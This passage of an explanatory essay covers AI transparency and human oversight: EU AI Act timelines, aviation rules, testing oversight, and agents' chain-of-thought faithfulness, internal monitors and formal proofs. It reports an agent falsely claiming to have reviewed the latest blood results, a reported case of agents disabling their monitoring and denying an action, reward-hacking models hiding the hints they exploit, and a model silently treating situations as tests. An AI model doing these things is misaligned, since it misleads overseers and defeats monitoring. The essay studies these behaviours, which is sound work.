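The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), a date the amendment did not change. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right before then.

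Older systems may remain exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a grid-monitoring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies the cost of redesigning equipment that already works, but an engineer in 2035 could be using a new installation whose provider never had to comply with Article 13. The 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities.

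For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. They could avoid duplicate paperwork, but much depends on what the Commission treats as equivalent. For example, a rule requiring a clear manual would not be equivalent to one requiring a display that lets a radiologist notice anomalies.

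One duty that already applies has become weaker. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support this knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. These changes matter to operators because the stricter requirement for competent and trained overseers does not begin until December 2027, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes them as small.

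### Aviation

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this instruction to more parts of aviation law but left the existing authorities and certification procedures in place.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed requirements for explanations to end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. These requirements are closer to the operator-centred definition than Article 13, which starts with the organisation using the system. Rules for a single industry can also be more specific. They could set different time limits for a warning during take-off and advice about a route, whereas the AI Act must use the same wording for power grids and university admissions.

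Neither approach would necessarily have covered MCAS. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which probably excludes software with fixed rules. The general rules for aviation have to cover such software.

### Measuring "sufficiently transparent"

Critics can fairly object that Article 13 gives no scale, threshold or test for sufficient transparency. One provider might think a clear manual is enough for the grid system, while another might add a live display of supply and demand. Both could say that deployers can interpret the output.

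Oversight is just as difficult to assess. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle requirements like those in Article 14. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no equivalent check for whether an engineer remains aware of over-reliance. Countries outside Europe face the same problem. The paper names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among those whose rules already call for human involvement in decisions made with AI, though in vaguer terms.

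Technical standards are usually expected to supply the detail missing from the Act, since a law covering so many uses could not sensibly set one number for all of them. Under the Act, European standards bodies write "harmonised standards". Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider can choose another method but then has to show that it works.

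Those standards are late. The 2026 amendment lists this delay, and delays in setting up national authorities, among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Data Protection Report noted in July 2026 that the extra time should allow the EU's standardisation committee to publish the standards. The amendment also calls for standards that combine the Act's requirements with existing product rules. Until standards are available, a provider designing a grid system for 2027 has to decide for itself what "sufficiently" means.

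Whether standards will resolve the criticism depends on what they require. The experiments with vehicles, ships and scans show that features such as an explanation panel, a confidence figure and an override button do not reliably help people reject wrong advice. A standard that required a list of such features would be easy to inspect and would give providers certainty. But the presumption of compliance could then make matters worse, because a provider could meet the standard with a display on which operators miss most errors.

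A standard could instead require a test like the one for the water plant's operators, in which trained engineers have ten minutes in a simulator to judge each recommendation. If the engineers caught 29 out of 29 faulty recommendations, the provider could be 95 per cent confident that engineers like them would catch at least 90 per cent of such faults. If they missed one, the test would need 46 faulty recommendations to support the same claim. These figures hold only if the trials are independent, so the provider should spread the trials over many engineers rather than test one person 29 times.

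Such a test would be expensive, and it could not answer every question before the sale, because the provider does not know how many engineers a company will have on duty at night or what other alarms will be sounding. The provider could test the system under stated conditions and list them in the instructions, which the company must follow. The company could then repeat a shorter version of the test with its own staff as part of their training.

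Müller and colleagues suggest an official transparency label with verifiable criteria. A label based on documents alone would help a buyer compare what suppliers disclose. It would be more useful to the grid engineer if it also gave the share of faulty recommendations that operators had caught and how much time they had to catch them.

The Commission can address this without waiting for the standards bodies. The amended Act requires it to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements and the deployer's duties. It could state in them that a provider should identify the deadline for each kind of decision and show that an overseer can check the output before that deadline.

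## Language-model agents: stated reasons, internal evidence and checkable results

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with other software, such as a database or an email account. An agent gives its operator far more to read than a planning aid or a power-grid adviser does, but much of that text is the model's own account of its work.

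Suppose a hospital agent prepares the list of medicines a patient will take home, and a pharmacist has five minutes to approve it. The patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors normally stop when a measure of kidney function called eGFR falls below 30. A blood test in March gave 62, but this morning's gave 24. The agent looked up only the March result and kept metformin on the list.

| What the pharmacist can see | Content in this case | Help with understanding | Help with verification |
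|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | "Kidney function is adequate, so metformin can continue" | Gives the reason, if it is the real one | Suggests what to check |
| The agent's report | "Reviewed the latest blood results and completed the list" | Gives the agent's account of its work | None, and here it is false |
| Log of actions | Opened the March result, saved the list | Shows what the agent did, but not why | Exposes the false report |
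| Result | A list that includes metformin | None | Good, if the pharmacist looks up this morning's test |

The log is better evidence than the agent's report only if separate software records it, because a log that the agent writes is also a report by the agent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which the report did not match the log because an agent had falsely denied an action.

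A practical drawback of logs is their length. If an agent takes 400 actions and the pharmacist spends five seconds on each, reading the log takes about 33 minutes. Asking for approval before each important step spreads the reading out, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated requests burden people. The paper adds that passing a decision to a person does not work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

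Approving a plan at the start is quicker but covers less. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, apply the concept of situation awareness to agents and point out that an agent may work out its path only as it goes, so what a person understood at the start may soon be out of date. The agent can also change between tasks, for example when its supplier updates the model, which makes past experience a poorer guide. They warn that people and an agent can share an understanding of a situation while the people lose real oversight. This would happen to a pharmacist who read only the agent's reasoning and agreed with it about the patient's kidneys when both were wrong.

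### Planting a hint

Developers call the written reasoning a chain of thought. It helps an operator understand a decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact produced the output. Nobody can tell this just by reading it, because an invented reason can be as convincing as a real one. Researchers therefore plant a cause that they know about and look for it in the text:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
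2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the fraction of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The rate is undefined if no hint influences the model.

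In a 2025 study, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in only 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

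Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint than smaller ones, and two models of the same size differed by 25 percentage points.

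The rates also depended on the hint and the scoring method. In the main analysis, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer. A different procedure searched the text for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

| The hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
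|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All influenced cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results for the professor hint depend heavily on the scoring method. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues separately for the same answer passes the word search, but a judge may decide that the argument did not rely on the hint. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same reasoning in three ways and concluded that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single number can capture. DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate, for example, was 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent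 in Young's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Some cases counted as influenced by the hint may also be coincidences. Extra text in a question can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a model that switches at random will pick the hinted answer one time in three. There would then be no influence for its reasoning to report, so the test would make the model look less faithful than it is.

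A hospital should therefore be wary of a supplier who advertises a single faithfulness rate. The differences between types of hint may be more useful. Models' explanations mentioned improper hints, such as a stolen answer key, most often, and ordinary ones, such as an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer, least often. A patient's file is full of ordinary hints, and an agent might copy last month's list or follow a consultant's old note, then justify the result on medical grounds. Exam questions differ greatly from hospital files, but if the pattern carries over, an agent's explanations are most likely to omit the influences that a pharmacist most needs to know about.

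### What reaches the operator

Even when the reasoning mentions an influence, the answer often leaves it out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases classed as influenced by a hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, neither did in 11.8 per cent, and only the answer did in 0.5 per cent. These figures come from keyword matching, so they count mentions and do not show whether the model relied on the hint, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident of the method. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning and in none of the answers.

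This matters because a busy operator may read only the answer, and some suppliers show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. A hospital that buys an agent for its visible reasoning should find out whether the pharmacist will see the full text or a summary. The full text is usually better evidence but takes longer to read, so a pharmacist with five minutes may be better off with a short answer that names the documents the agent used.

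In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting the hint from an explanation does not prove the explanation unfaithful. A model carries out many calculations in parallel, and any account of them in sentences has to leave things out, so the explanation may be incomplete without being false. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. Models were also much more likely to mention the hint when given more computation to answer.

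The objection is a good reason not to accuse a model of deception whenever it omits something, but it is less reassuring to an operator. If the agent relied on an old letter and mentioned only sound medical reasons, the pharmacist will not think to check the letter, whether the explanation was false or merely incomplete. That distinction matters more to the developer, who might fix an incomplete explanation by asking for a longer one.

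The hint test may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can adopt a hinted answer in one step, but it may need to write down the intermediate steps of a complicated plan to carry it out. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors, whether people or programs, detect more misbehaviour when they read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It reports that the most advanced models can generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

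Reading an agent's incomplete reasoning can lower a risk without removing it. Suppose 10 of every 100 medicine lists rely on an out-of-date document, and the reasoning mentions the document in 7 of those 10 cases. A pharmacist who reads the reasoning for all 100 lists can catch those 7. Of the remaining 93 lists, 3 still rely on an out-of-date document, so the chance of this problem has fallen from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. This reduction is useful, provided the pharmacist does not treat the 93 lists as safe.

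Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. In the metformin example, the reasoning may accurately describe a decision that relied on the wrong blood test. It helps the pharmacist verify the decision mainly by identifying which fact to look up, and it would help more if it included the test's value and date. The pharmacist could quickly question "eGFR 62, 3 March" but might not think to doubt "kidney function is adequate".

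### Turning a model's activity into text

If a model's stated reasoning leaves something out, researchers can look for it inside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That other evidence can include activity inside the model. The primer cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers understand poorly.

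Interest in internal evidence has grown because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for a May 2026 report on how people's ability to oversee AI might weaken. The institute examined five sources of evidence, including written reasoning and internal activity, and identified ways each could become less useful.

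A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into sentences with two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of the numbers, and the other tries to recover them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score badly.

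The training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. A description could contain a false detail that the second copy has learned to ignore while still producing the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, which seems essential because the technique can produce plausible but false descriptions.

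Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved from trying to explain its models completely, which Lindsey reports has proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in everyday use with systems based on tools that turn internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A company can reasonably use such a monitor as an extra alarm if it keeps checking logs and results, which may reveal problems the monitor misses.

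### Who would have to read it

A description of Claude's activity makes the model more transparent to Anthropic's staff, who know nothing about the patient. The pharmacist may never see the description, and it doesn't make the medicine list any more transparent to them.

The raw descriptions would probably not help the pharmacist much. The model has a new internal state for each fragment of text, so one list could produce thousands of descriptions, some of them wrong. The pharmacist would need training to interpret them and would have less time for the blood results.

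A monitor could do the reading instead and alert the pharmacist, but the alert would need to give the pharmacist something to check. "The agent appears to be relying on a kidney result from March" is more useful than "Unusual internal activity, score 0.83" because the pharmacist can open the record in seconds and see whether the alert is right. As with any other alarm, the pharmacist would also need to know how often these alerts are false.

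Access is another obstacle. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so it depends on the supplier to run the monitor and pass on alerts in time. It could do the monitoring itself if it ran an open-weight model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made translators for several popular open models, but few hospitals employ anyone who could judge the output.

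Internal evidence seems best suited to investigations. Lindsey mentions cases of unwanted behaviour in which the inquiry depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent overlooked this morning's test or disregarded it could learn something from the agent's internal activity that isn't in any log. That would come too late to help the patient. Internal evidence would not have helped much with verification either, since the agent's activity might have shown the same honest mistake as its stated reasoning.

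### Results that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can now verify results that nobody has read in full. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

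A fairly small program can check the proof because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, which can be applied without understanding the overall strategy. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, or on whether the AI explained them faithfully. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing improper. That takes expertise but far less reading than checking every step, because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means.

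Someone who runs the checker knows that the theorem is true but may not know why, like the water-plant operator who has a test kit and a screen that shows only "2.6". Mathematicians also want to know why, and a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared five days later gives them a better chance of finding out. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed that version too.

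The same method works on software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust that compiling the programmer's version introduced no errors.

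A proof of this kind can cover every possible input to a program at once, while a test covers only the inputs chosen for it. An input of only eight bytes has about 18 quintillion possible values. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. According to Anthropic, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says the new project has a billion lines of Rocq, another language for proofs, all of which Claude wrote.

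### What a proof leaves open

A proof's guarantee depends on its specification, the exact statement of what the software must or must not do. One property in Anthropic's project is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time, and to inputs up to a set size. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it does not establish that the library gives correct answers, since a library that returned zero for every input would never crash either.

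Keles is optimistic about such proofs overall, but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They describe a programmer at Anthropic who asked Claude to express some of the company's software in Lean. This exposed real bugs and led to 16 sets of corrections, but did not establish that the remaining code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the work remaining difficult, but the chlorine formula supports their argument.

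Suppose the water company wants a proof that its dosing formula always brings the residual to 0.7 milligrams per litre. The software estimates the residual as the new dose minus the chlorine that the water uses up:

new dose − (current dose − analyser reading) = 0.7 + (current dose − analyser reading) − (current dose − analyser reading) = 0.7

The proof takes one line and holds for every possible reading. On the night when dirt clogs the analyser, the formula's recommendation is still 2.6, and the true residual still rises to 1.3. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the reading in the computer, which the specification assumes matches the residual in the water.

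A more cautious specification might forbid the software from raising the dose by more than 0.3 unless the operator enters a result from the test kit. An engineer could prove that the software obeys this rule. With a clogged analyser and unchanged water, the residual would rise only to 1.0, just within the limit. But if the river had changed and the water was using up 1.9, a dose of 2.3 would leave only 0.4, too little to keep the water safe. Somebody has to decide which danger matters more, because that can't be settled by proof.

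Most decisions in a plant or hospital are harder still to put in this form. A proof needs an exact statement and must take its facts as given. "This patient has pneumonia" has no definition that a computer could apply to every case, and the facts come from sensors, samples and people, any of which may be wrong. Even a perfect specification would be little help to an operator with ten minutes and no way to check the readings. Proofs are better suited to fixed parts of the equipment, such as the software that stops a radiation machine from exceeding its maximum dose. Engineers can verify these parts before use, without a deadline.

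Hospitals can still use the underlying idea of having simple, separate software check the result, whatever reasons the agent gives. A short program could look up the newest eGFR for every patient and stop any list that included metformin when the value was below 30. It would have caught the mistake in the example. Pharmacists would have to write such a rule for each drug and keep it up to date, and they would need a way to overrule it for unusual patients. The program also would not detect a blood sample from the wrong patient, so someone who knows the patient would still have to notice that the result looks odd.
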